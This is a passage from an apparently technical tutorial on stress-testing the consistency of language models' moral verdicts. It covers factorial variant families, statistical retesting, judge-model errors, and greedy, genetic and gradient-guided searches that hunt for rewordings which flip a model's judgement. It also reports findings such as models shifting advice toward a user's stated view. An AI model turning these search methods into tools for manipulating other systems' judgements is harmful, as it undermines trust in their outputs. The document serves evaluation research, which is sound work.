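An adaptive search can go wrong earlier, because each step builds on the best result of the previous one. Suppose the search tries twenty variants of the locker story, and the model's true probability of answering "wrong" is 90% for each. With ten answers per variant, there is a 77% chance that at least one variant shows a rate of 70% or lower. The program counts this as progress and continues from that variant, though its next changes are no more likely to succeed than if it had picked a variant at random.

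Real violations also look larger than they are. Suppose the model calls the search wrong 90% of the time in one wording and 50% in the other, a true gap of 40 points. With ten answers to each wording, the pair passes the 50-point threshold about 40% of the time, and when it does, the average gap is 58 points. If the tester asks again, the gap will average 40 points. This is regression to the mean. An extreme score is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new answers.

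Taking the largest of several differences inflates a score even without a search. Elkins and Chun's index is the highest endorsement rate minus the lowest, so random variation can only push it above zero. They simulated models unaffected by framing and subtracted the average simulated index, which lowered Gemini-3-Flash's index from 0.18 to 0.07. All 16 models still had a higher index than any of the 2,000 simulations, so none was perfectly stable.

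A search can screen out false violations by testing each apparent violation again on new answers that played no part in selecting it. In the worked example, each of the 13 false violations would have a 0.13% chance of passing the same test again, so one would survive in only about one in sixty such searches. But the same test would reject a real gap of 40 points 60% of the time, so it is better to collect more answers at this stage and use a lower threshold. With 50 new answers per wording, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 40-point gap clearly from zero. Retesting 50 apparent violations this way takes 5,000 queries, compared with 200,000 for the search itself.

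If a tester counts as a violation any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, 10,000 tests of a perfectly consistent model could yield up to 500 false violations. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0005%. With ten answers per wording and a true rate of 90%, only a gap of at least 80 percentage points would then count, and the search would miss most real violations.

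The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among those the tester accepts. It ranks the $m$ results from the least to the most likely under chance. If $p_{(k)}$ is the probability for the result at rank $k$, the tester finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. Elkins and Chun applied this to 224 tests, one for each model and dilemma, and found significant framing effects in 62% of them. That is about 139 results, of which chance should account for about seven at most.

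Corrections for multiple testing are hard to apply to an adaptive search because the number of tests must include every pair the program scored and discarded, and each choice of pair depended on earlier results. Testers can largely avoid this problem by using the search only to find candidates, then retesting those candidates on fresh samples. They then need to correct only for the number of candidates retested.

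A confirmed find establishes that the model treats these two texts differently. How often it does so on other cases is a separate question, and repetition alone can't answer it. Wang splits the variation in a test result into prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

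Collecting more answers per question reduces only the variation among answers to the same question. In the code tests of *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Testers can remove much of the data noise from a comparison of two models by giving both the same cases, so that difficult cases affect both scores. Wang found that after this pairing, prediction noise is usually larger than the remaining data noise, so averaging repeated answers becomes worthwhile again. On a coding test of 164 problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

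### Reading the answers

The examples so far assume that the program records each answer correctly. Elkins and Chun tested this assumption with their human coding of 198 answers. Two people classified each answer as supporting the act, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, expressing uncertainty, or refusing to judge. The agree/disagree score had counted 102 of these answers as endorsements, but the coders rejected 39 of them (38%). In 25 of the 39, the model's explanation opposed the act. The rest were mostly uncertain answers (eight) or refusals (five).

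The errors were much more common in some framings than in others. Under "they should do the act", all nine apparent endorsements were real, while under "they should not pursue the goal if it means the act", 26 of 57 were not. A scoring error that depends on the framing looks just like sensitivity to the framing. Averaged over the 16 models, the agree/disagree score puts endorsement at about 28% in the first framing and 65% in the second, compared with human-coded estimates of 34% and 42%. Elkins and Chun accept that the dramatic figures for negated framings largely reflect opposition and refusals that the score counted as endorsement. Their human sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between framings comes from how the models used the words "agree" and "disagree".

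In 13% of the coded answers, the explanation contradicted the stated decision. The rate was 32% for the small open models and below 5% for the commercial ones. It isn't obvious whether the decision or the explanation should count as the model's judgement. The response format made the model decide before explaining, so the explanation may only be a later justification. A program that acts on the decision would let the manager open the locker, while a person who reads the explanation would conclude that the manager shouldn't. Either choice is defensible, but a tester has to choose before the search begins and apply the same choice to every wording.

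Many testers use a second language model, called a judge, to classify answers. Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the human labels 81% of the time but never recorded an abstention. Only 24 of the 198 answers neither supported nor opposed the act, so a judge that misclassified all of them could still have matched the human labels 88% of the time. Elkins and Chun therefore used a measure that averages performance over the five categories, so that rare categories count as much as common ones. They required a score of 0.70, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.35. The newer GPT-5-mini sorted every answer into support or opposition.

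An adversarial search could exploit the judge's errors in reading answers. Suppose the model's answer to one wording is that the locker search was wrong, and its answer to another is that it depends on company policy, which the judge records as "acceptable". The program scores this as a complete reversal and generates more wordings that elicit "it depends", because these get the highest scores. Confirmation on fresh samples doesn't help, since the model will hedge again and the judge will misread it again.

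Even a small error rate in the judge can produce more false violations than real ones. Suppose a model is inconsistent on 100 of 10,000 pairs, and the judge wrongly flags a conflict in 2% of the rest. The search will report about 198 false violations alongside the 100 real ones.

The highest violation scores deserve particular suspicion. Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to negated forecasting questions and found that the model had misread the question in many of the largest violations. In others, it understood the question but reported the probability of the opposite event. These are real failures of reading or reporting, rather than conflicting views about the future.

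Repeated runs catch random errors but not systematic ones, which need other checks. The first is to let the model abstain and to record abstentions separately from both verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models withheld a verdict in 21% of cases when they could answer freely, compared with 2% or less under two formats that asked for a verdict. A change from "wrong" to "it depends" may still interest a tester, but it isn't a reversal. Testers should also count unreadable answers instead of just discarding them, because if eight of ten answers to a variant are unreadable, its verdict rate is based on only two answers.

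A second judge, preferably from another developer, can flag answers that the first may have misread. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it appears, because they can share a bias, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini did. It makes sense for human coders to review the disagreements and a random sample of the finds on which the judges agree. The sample should come from the finds rather than from all answers, because the search concentrates the judge's errors there. A judge can also be wrong about whether two cases are equivalent, and reading the answers alone won't reveal that. The coders shouldn't know which answer belongs to the seed or what verdict the program recorded.

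Human coders also disagree. Elkins and Chun's two coders chose the same stance for 82% of the answers, and the project lead settled the disagreements. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-form answers into five verdicts. The two coders agreed on the verdict for 66% of the answers, and on whether the answer blamed the narrator at all for 89%. A flip between blaming the narrator and clearing them is therefore more trustworthy than a flip between two neighbouring labels.

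## Generating families of variants from one case

*SaGE* (2024) used a fixed procedure that varied questions only by paraphrasing them. The researchers drew 10,000 moral questions at random from a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, and had Vicuna-13b, a small open language model, write five paraphrases of each. They kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of how well a rewording keeps the meaning while changing the words. Eleven models then answered the resulting 50,000 questions.

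The results are hard to interpret. The consistency score compares the meanings of answers rather than their verdicts, so two answers that condemn the locker search for different reasons lower it. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, applied a similar score to the paraphrased questions and got 0.860, while the answers of five models scored between 0.457 and 0.681. The answers varied more than the questions, but nobody checked all the paraphrases, so some of the spread may come from changes in the questions' meaning. The two papers give the top score of 0.681 to different OpenAI models, so it is best not to rank the models by it.

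Another experiment suggests that the wording did matter. On 500 questions, *SaGE* compared five answers to the same wording with answers to five paraphrases, at several temperatures. Raising the temperature made the repeated answers less alike but hardly changed how much the answers to paraphrases differed.

### Templates, lists and rewriting

A template is a text with slots, such as "The BOSS opens the WORKER's locker without asking, after a COLLEAGUE reports a theft." A substitution list gives the words that may fill each slot. With three words for the boss, three for the worker and two for the colleague, a program can produce 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. The tester can read the whole list and decide once that all 18 should receive the same verdict. However, a template only fits seeds with the right slots.

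Stories that people have told in their own words have no slots to fill, so testers usually have a language model rewrite them under instructions. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva wrote a separate instruction for each type of change. For trivial details, the model is told to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as turning a sunny day into a rainy one. It must leave relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged and alter no more than 10% of the text.

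Instructions like these work on almost any story, but the tester no longer knows exactly what has changed. The model may alter the weather in one story and the location of a conversation in another, so someone has to check at least a sample of the rewrites.

### Varying several features at once

A recipe can change one feature at a time, or it can produce every combination of several features, which statisticians call a factorial design. The table below shows all eight combinations for the locker case, using three features with two versions each. None of these features should affect the verdict. The wrongness ratings are invented, and any rating above 0.5 counts as "wrong".

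| Narration | Word for the boss | Theft report comes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person | Manager | Last | 0.30 (seed) |
| Third person | Manager | First | 0.30 |
| Third person | Supervisor | Last | 0.35 |
| Third person | Supervisor | First | 0.35 |
| Boss as "I" | Manager | Last | 0.40 |
| Boss as "I" | Manager | First | 0.60 |
| Boss as "I" | Supervisor | Last | 0.45 |
| Boss as "I" | Supervisor | First | 0.65 |

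With $k$ features in two versions each, a case family has $2^k$ members, which can be paired in

$$\frac{2^k(2^k - 1)}{2}$$

ways. In $k \, 2^{k-1}$ of these pairs, the members differ in only one feature. Here there are eight members (the seed and seven variants) and 28 pairs, of which 12 differ in a single feature, four for each feature. Averaging over the four pairs that differ only in narration, we find that switching to "I" raises the rating by 0.20.

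The design also reveals combined effects. Moving the theft report to the front doesn't change the rating in the third person but raises it by 0.20 when the boss tells the story. Making only one change at a time would have produced ratings of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, with no flips. The full family has two flips among seven variants, a flip rate of 29%.

Counting flipped variants is better than counting conflicting pairs. The two members rated "wrong" each conflict with the other six, so 12 of the 28 pairs are violations, but this counts each flip six times.

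A family can also include a feature that ought to matter. Suppose that in half the versions the manager also reads the private letters in the locker. The family now has 16 versions, which form 120 pairs. In 56 pairs the conduct is the same, so the verdicts should match. In the other 64, the manager reads the letters in only one version, and that version's rating should be at least as high as the other's.

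Factorial families grow quickly. Ten features in two versions each give 1,024 members, or 10,240 queries for a single seed if the tester collects ten answers per member. A tester can save queries by running a balanced fraction of the family. In the table, the first, fourth, sixth and seventh rows together contain every combination of any two features, and they include one of the flips. But with only these four rows, the tester can't separate the effect of the word "supervisor" from the combined effect of the other two features, and would estimate that "supervisor" lowers the rating by 0.05 when it actually raises it by 0.05.

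### Eleven changes to 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed one feature at a time. They started with 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four models from other developers then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or said that they needed more information. The researchers did not use Gemini as a judge because models may favour text they have written. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and approved nearly all.

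The table shows how often each change flipped the verdict, with examples adapted to the locker case where the manager is the narrator.

| Kind of change | Change | Example | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a background sentence | Omit the manager's age | 7.9% |
| Surface | Alter a trivial detail | A rainy day becomes sunny | 6.9% |
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | A remark about the weather | 8.1% |
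| Viewpoint | First person, without the forum's language | "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Viewpoint | Third person | "The main person opened the locker" | 27.3% |
| Persuasion (against narrator) | Self-doubt | "I feel like I messed up" | 10.5% |
| Persuasion (against narrator) | Other people's blame | "Most people say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Persuasion (against narrator) | Admission of a habit | "This isn't the first time" | 12.1% |
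| Persuasion (for narrator) | Self-defence | "I did nothing wrong" | 11.0% |
| Persuasion (for narrator) | Other people's support | "Everyone says I was right" | 9.1% |
| Persuasion (for narrator) | The other party's habit | "They've done this before" | 10.6% |

Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts overall. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this as noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the unaltered posts. This is too generous to the models, because their rate of self-disagreement overstates how often chance alone would flip a verdict. The researchers counted a model as disagreeing with itself unless three runs all gave the same verdict. If a model says "wrong" 90% of the time, three runs fail to match 27% of the time, but chance flips only 12% of verdicts under their method of comparison. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface changes and disagreed with itself on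 only 3.9% of posts, so even trivial edits seem to have affected at least this model.

Changing the viewpoint has a much larger effect, at 24.3% overall. The effect ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, well above every model's self-disagreement. Stability under surface changes is a poor predictor of stability under changes of viewpoint. In 59% of the dilemmas, no verdict flipped under surface changes, but 37.9% of all dilemmas were stable in this way and still flipped when the viewpoint changed. If both figures count dilemmas in the same way, that is nearly two-thirds of the dilemmas that were stable under surface changes.

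However, the answer labels may have changed along with the viewpoint. The paper states that the instructions were identical for every version of a story, but the prompts in its appendix differ. The prompts for the original posts use the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while those for the viewpoint variants use labels such as "at fault" or "in the wrong". A manager can be at fault for opening a locker without being an asshole, so some of the flips may be correct answers to a different question. Oh and Demberg's experiments also showed that changing the labels alone can change a model's choice. The 24.3% is therefore best read as the joint effect of viewpoint and labels. To separate them, a tester would need a small factorial design with two viewpoints and two sets of labels.

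The persuasion results raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether or how the verdict should change. If the manager admits to having opened lockers before, that suggests a habit, and a sensible judge might blame the manager more. The 10.8% of verdicts that flipped under persuasion therefore can't all count as violations. At most, the tester can predict the direction of the change, and the models did not always follow it. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the rewriting model replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

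This is not obviously a mistake either. The rewriting model had instructions to remove any admission of doubt that contradicted the self-defence, and in one example it removed the narrator's "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse is a fact about the narrator, and many people would count it in someone's favour.

Most flips (58%) reversed the verdict on whether the narrator was at fault. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, while verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often. The paper gives conflicting rates for these categories (both 30.2% and 54.0% for verdicts that blamed no one), so only the ranking seems safe to use.

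### Changing how the model has to answer

A recipe can also keep the story the same and change how the tester asks for a verdict, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the protocol. In their standard prompt, they asked for the verdict before the explanation. They also tried asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions into the system message (a separate text that developers use to set up a model), and sending the story without instructions. The next table compares these alternatives with the changes to the story.

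| Model | Self-disagreement | Surface | Viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

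GPT-4.1 gave the most stable verdicts when asked the same question again, but it was the most sensitive to the placement of the instructions. A tester who used only one protocol could easily mistake an effect of that protocol for a settled moral view. Without instructions, the share of the models' verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything in the story, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the two sets of figures come from different samples. The story figures cover all 2,939 posts. The verdict blamed only the other party in 55.6% of these, and such verdicts rarely flip. The protocol figures come from 100 unaltered posts, which they chose so that the four main verdicts were equally common in GPT-4.1's first run. Fragile verdicts are therefore more common in the protocol sample,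 which would raise its flip rates even if the protocol mattered no more than the viewpoint.

The last column also depends on a language model, which sorted the free-form answers into the five verdicts. In a check on 59 answers, it agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with the other only 56%. Some of the 55% must be sorting errors, but the fall in blame for the narrator is probably too large for errors to explain fully.

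Models that reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model did so in 58.6% of cases and its reasoning model in 61.3%.

### Changing the conversation

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) built full factorial families of conversations from 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday human problems and half situations an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it. A language model separated the situation from the two reasons, and a program placed the pieces into fixed templates for the user's messages. The target model could answer freely each time, and the user always ended by asking, "So what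 do I do?"

For the locker case, the features would be:

- Order: the user mentions the theft report before the employee's privacy, or after it.
- Length: the user gives both reasons in one message, or in two messages with a reply from the model in between.
- The user's view: the user says "I think I should open the locker", says the opposite, or states no view.
- Additions: the user adds nothing, a new and relevant constraint, or a remark about the weather. The last two also appear in capital letters, to suggest emotion.

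That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations for each dilemma, or 48,000 across 200 dilemmas and four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). A judge model rated the advice in each reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a check by two human raters, its ratings matched theirs exactly in 86% of cases.

Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation for or against the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages flipped it in 10% to 24%. The factorial design also shows that these two features interact. When both reasons came in a single message, their order had no significant effect on the average rating. When they came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one, an effect that varying order only within single messages would not have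 revealed.

Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at temperature zero, and did not measure how often a model's answer changes when the same conversation is repeated. Some of the individual flips may therefore be chance. Chance can't easily explain the average shift, because random flips should go in both directions about equally often, and these flips favoured the later reason in every model.

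The user's stated view had a smaller effect. It moved the average rating towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points (2% to 6.5% of the two-point scale) in the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant effect.

Here too, one can question whether the verdict should stay the same. Tennant and colleagues grant that good advice requires understanding the user's preferences, but they argue that a model should give the best available reasons instead of looking for reasons to support what the user already wants. Their argument is convincing for the locker case, because the manager's opinion has no bearing on the employee's right to privacy. It is less convincing for another of their dilemmas, in which a couple ask whether to use a surrogate mother, because the couple's leaning is some evidence of which choice they could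 accept.

The remark about the weather moved each model's rating by less than 0.03 points on average, although a few flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The models weren't ignoring the later messages, because relevant constraints moved their ratings on the everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 points. To produce these constraints, a second language model read the conversation and wrote an obstacle to whatever the target model had advised, such as a deadline in ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings moved less than the other models' did, and on the AI-agent dilemmas they shifted by only 0.15 points when the new constraint favoured the action.

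### What a fixed recipe gains and misses

The main advantage of a recipe is that the tester decides how the answers should relate before seeing them. If a model changes its judgement when the reasons are reordered, nobody has to argue about whether the two conversations were equivalent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not have this step for the persuasion cues, so they could count the changed judgements but not say how many were mistakes.

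A recipe also lets testers estimate how often a type of change flips a model's judgement. Because the researchers applied every change to every post, the 8.1% rate for an added sentence estimates how often such a sentence would flip these models' judgements on similar posts from the same forum. A tester can also run the same rewrites on a later model and compare the rates.

It is safer to report a flip rate for each change than an overall rate, which depends on the mix of changes tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 12.4% of verdicts flipped across all eleven changes, of which six were persuasion cues and only two were changes of viewpoint. Weighting each kind of change equally would give 14.2% from the same data. A tester could also lower the overall rate by adding more trivial changes, such as remarks about the weather.

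The queries that a recipe uses to test changes can be informative even when the changes have no effect. Tennant and colleagues ran 19,200 conversations, two-fifths of their total, in which the user added an irrelevant remark. An adaptive search would have dropped that feature early, and nobody would have learned how little it matters, which is useful to know about models that people consult for advice.

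The more serious limitation is that a recipe can find only the effects of features someone thought to vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not vary the order of the reasons or spread a story over several messages, so they could not have found the preference for the later reason. Tennant and colleagues always had the user speak in the first person, so they could not have found an effect of viewpoint. Each recipe left out a feature that changed a large share of verdicts in the other study. Both also left out other features that might sway a model in the locker case, such as whether the story calls it "the company's locker" or "her locker". A tester can add such a feature once someone has thought of it, but running the existing recipe on more seeds will not reveal it.

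## Optimising a case to increase the inconsistency

An optimiser, unlike a recipe, uses the scores of earlier variants to decide what to try next. Let $f(x)$ be the share of repeated answers that call the act in case $x$ wrong. Starting from the seed $x$, the program looks for the variant $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; |f(x) - f(x')| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(x, x') \geq e, \;\; N(x') \geq n.$$

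Here $E$ scores how nearly the two texts describe the same case, and $N$ scores how natural the variant is. People or other models supply these scores, and the tester sets the minimums $e$ and $n$. Without these minimums, the program would soon start changing the facts of the locker search, for example by having the employee agree to it, because that is the easiest way to change the verdict.

*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) multiplies the two quantities instead of setting a minimum. It scores types of text change, such as deleting letters, by their failure rate (the share of texts on which the change alters the model's answer) times the similarity between the original and altered texts. In the paper's illustration, a change that introduces a few typing errors has a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87,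 so it scores 0.29. Another change, which deletes so many letters that the text is barely readable, has a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, so it scores 0.07.

Multiplying failure rate by similarity ranks these two sensibly, but a high enough failure rate can outweigh a loss of meaning. A change with a failure rate of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.45 and rank above both. For moral cases a fixed minimum similarity seems safer, because a variant that describes a different act is useless however much the verdict changes. However, the search then tends to end just above the minimum, because the permitted variants that differ most from the seed usually offer the most room for changing the answer.

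The tester can avoid scoring equivalence by letting the program rewrite the seed itself and deriving the variant from it by a fixed rule $T$:

$$\max_{x} \; |f(x) - f(T(x))| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x) \geq n.$$

If $T$ swaps the order of the two options, the program can change the locker to a desk and the theft to drug dealing, and the two orderings will still offer the same choice. But the tester then no longer learns anything from the search about the original locker case.

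### Random and greedy search

The simplest method draws permitted variants at random, scores each one and keeps the best. A more complex method is worth using only if it finds more than this baseline with the same number of queries. If a share $q$ of the variants are violations, random search needs $1/q$ tries on average to find one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, so a random search over such changes would find a flip about every four tries. An optimiser can add little there, but it becomes useful when violations are rare or when the tester wants the largest ones.

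Greedy search tries every single change to the current text, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. In the invented ratings from the factorial design, the seed has a wrongness rating of 0.30. Having the boss tell the story as "I" raises it to 0.40, using "supervisor" raises it to 0.35, and moving the theft report to the front leaves it at 0.30. The program keeps the "I" and tries the other two changes on top of it. Using "supervisor" now gives 0.45, and moving the report gives 0.60, which flips the verdict after five variants have been scored. With ten features in two versions each, greedy search scores at most 55 variants, while the full design has 1,023 besides the seed.

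The same procedure works on single words if the tester supplies substitutes for each, or on whole sentences if there are several versions of each.

Greedy search fails when changes work only in combination. Suppose that telling the story in the first person and moving the report each had no effect alone but together raised the rating to 0.60. The program would choose "supervisor" in the first round because its score of 0.35 is the highest available. In the second round, neither of the other changes would improve on 0.35, so the search would stop without finding the flip. Restarting from several random variants helps, as does developing many variants at once.

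### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of variants and uses each variant's score as its fitness. In each generation, it selects fitter variants as parents, recombines them into new variants, and mutates some of the new variants with a random change. The following version treats the locker story as a text with ten slots.

```
slots = narrator, word for the boss, position of the theft report,
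        and seven others, with five permitted choices for each
seed_rate = share of "wrong" in 50 answers to the seed
finds = empty list
population = 50 random variants that pass both checks

repeat 20 times:
    for each variant in population:
        rate = share of "wrong" in 10 new answers
        fitness = |rate - seed_rate|
        if fitness >= 0.5: add variant to finds

    children = empty list
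    while children has fewer than 50 members:
        parent_1 = fittest of 5 variants drawn at random
        parent_2 = fittest of 5 variants drawn at random
        child = for each slot, the choice of either parent at random
        with probability 0.3: change one slot of child at random
        if E(seed, child) >= e and N(child) >= n:
            add child to children
    population = children

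for each variant in finds:
    collect 50 new answers; keep the variant if the gap persists
```

Ten slots with five choices each allow about 9.8 million stories. The program scores 1,000 of them, or fewer if some recur, and uses 10,000 queries before the final retest.

Recombination can bring together changes that arose separately. In the invented ratings, the version told as "I" has a rating of 0.40, and the third-person version with "supervisor" and the report at the front has 0.35. A child with the narrator and the word "manager" from the first version and the position of the report from the second has 0.60. This depends on the slots, because splicing two freely written stories in the middle would usually produce nonsense. A language model can propose changes to such text instead.

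Choosing parents by small random draws, rather than always taking the best variants, keeps some mediocre ones in the population. Their changes may matter later in combination with others. Even so, a population often fills up with near-copies of one successful variant, and testers then restart from new random variants.

Noise can also mislead the search, because a worthless variant can score well by luck when the target model's answers vary. The program above collects new answers in every generation, so a lucky score lasts only one generation. Hyun and colleagues store each result and reuse it when the same change and text come up again. This saves queries, but a stored lucky score can keep a worthless variant in the population for the rest of the search.

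Hyun and colleagues compared four genetic algorithms with random search on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The algorithms looked for groups of text changes that caused many failures while using few tokens, the units of text by which companies charge. One of the genetic algorithms, MOEA/D, gave the best result in every experiment but needed the most computation. Replacing words with synonyms that fit the context was among the most effective changes for both models. The study is only indirect evidence about how well a genetic search would do on moral stories, because the tasks were ordinary text processing, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and the search selected types of change rather than individual cases.

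### Using the model's internals

Random, greedy and genetic search are black-box methods. They need only the target model's answers, so they work on commercial systems. White-box methods also use the numbers inside the model to decide which part of a text to change.

The program can use attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input, to choose which phrase to rewrite first. If the weights are largest on "without asking", the program starts there instead of trying every phrase in turn. A heavily weighted phrase doesn't necessarily decide the answer, so the program still has to query the model to see whether the rewrite had any effect.

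Gradients give more specific information. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how fast the score would rise if each number increased slightly. With an image, a program can follow the gradient by making pixels a little lighter or darker. Text is discrete, so a program can't change a word such as "manager" by a small amount and get another word.

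Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "manager" were $(1.0, 0.2)$ and the gradient of the wrongness rating were $g = (0.5, -0.3)$. A small step along the gradient leads to $(1.05, 0.17)$, which is not the embedding of any word. The program has to estimate the effect of jumping from the current word $w$ to a real alternative $w'$:

$$\Delta \approx (e_{w'} - e_w) \cdot g,$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of $w$. If "supervisor" is $(1.2, 0.1)$, the estimated change is $0.2 \times 0.5 + (-0.1) \times (-0.3) = 0.13$. If "boss" is $(0.7, 0.4)$, it is $-0.21$. The program would try "supervisor" first.

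One gradient calculation can rank every word in the vocabulary in this way, which would otherwise take thousands of queries. But the formula is accurate only for small steps, and the distance between two words is usually large, so the program has to check the best candidates with real queries. The ranking also doesn't account for meaning. "Burglar" may score higher than "supervisor", so the tester still needs the minimums or a list of permitted words. If the model reasons before answering, an ordinary gradient can't pass from the verdict back through the reasoning to the story, because each word of the reasoning is a discrete choice.

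| Method | How it chooses the next change | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | By chance | Answers |
| Greedy substitution | Best single change so far | Answers |
| Genetic search | Recombines and mutates the fittest variants | Answers |
| Attention-guided search | Rewrites the part with the largest weight | Attention weights |
| Gradient-guided search | Estimates the effect of each replacement word | All of the model's parameters |

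Greedy and genetic search need far fewer queries if the developer discloses the probability of each verdict.

### Chess positions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues published two comparisons of targeted and random case selection. The first used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers generated positions with eight pieces and no pawns. Rotating or reflecting such a board does not change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

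The genetic algorithm began with 1,000 random boards. A board's fitness was the difference between its rating and the rating of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. Mutations included moving a piece, exchanging one type of piece for another on both sides, and changing whose turn it was. Recombination swapped pieces between two boards. The algorithm restarted with new boards after every 20 generations until it had analysed 50,000 positions, the same number as the random search. The search changed only the seeds and kept the rule $T$ fixed, so even drastic mutations could not make a reported violation invalid.

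The table gives the share of positions whose gap exceeded each threshold.

| Gap in rating | Random | Genetic, run 1 | Genetic, run 2 | Genetic, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the genetic search found up to nine times as many failures as random search. That is the ratio in the last row for the first run, and the ratio for the second run is about twenty. Both ratios are imprecise, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. The row above is more reliable because it is based on more positions, about 25 for random search and 100 to 250 for the genetic runs.

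The genetic search found fewer small failures than random search, and Fluri and colleagues do not explain why. Selection is probably part of the reason, because a board with a gap of 0.06 has little chance of becoming a parent when others have gaps of 0.5. The program therefore concentrates on the relatives of a few boards with large gaps. If large failures are isolated, many of those relatives will have almost no gap. Random search samples boards evenly, so it finds the small gaps that are common everywhere.

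The two searches may also have measured different things. Elsewhere in the paper, the random search records the largest gap over seven rotations and reflections, while the genetic search used only the 180-degree rotation. Fluri and colleagues don't state which measure produced the random column. If it was the largest of seven, the comparison is biased against the genetic search. If the seven gaps were independent, a 2.3% chance of each exceeding 0.05 would be enough to produce the 15.0%. The genetic search's 8.9% would then be almost four times the random search's rate for the 180-degree rotation alone. The gaps are surely not independent, so that rate would lie between 2.3% and 15%.

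Counting positions can also make a genetic search look more effective than it is. Each mutation leaves most of the board unchanged, so a hundred failures may descend from a few ancestors and share one cause. To count a model's distinct weaknesses, a tester would first need to group related failures.

Optimisation should matter more as models improve, because random sampling should find fewer failures. In another test, Fluri and colleagues checked whether Leela's rating stayed the same after it played its own recommended move. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of positions at the standard setting, and in 0.03% when the engine examined eight times as many continuations. Finding one such failure by random sampling would take about 500 positions at the standard setting and about 3,300 with the larger search.

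The size of the advantage doesn't carry over to moral cases, though. The researchers ran Leela with almost no randomness, so a large gap was never just luck, and the rotated boards were exactly equivalent. In a search on the locker story, a large gap could be luck, and the versions of the story aren't exactly equivalent.

### Human-rights cases

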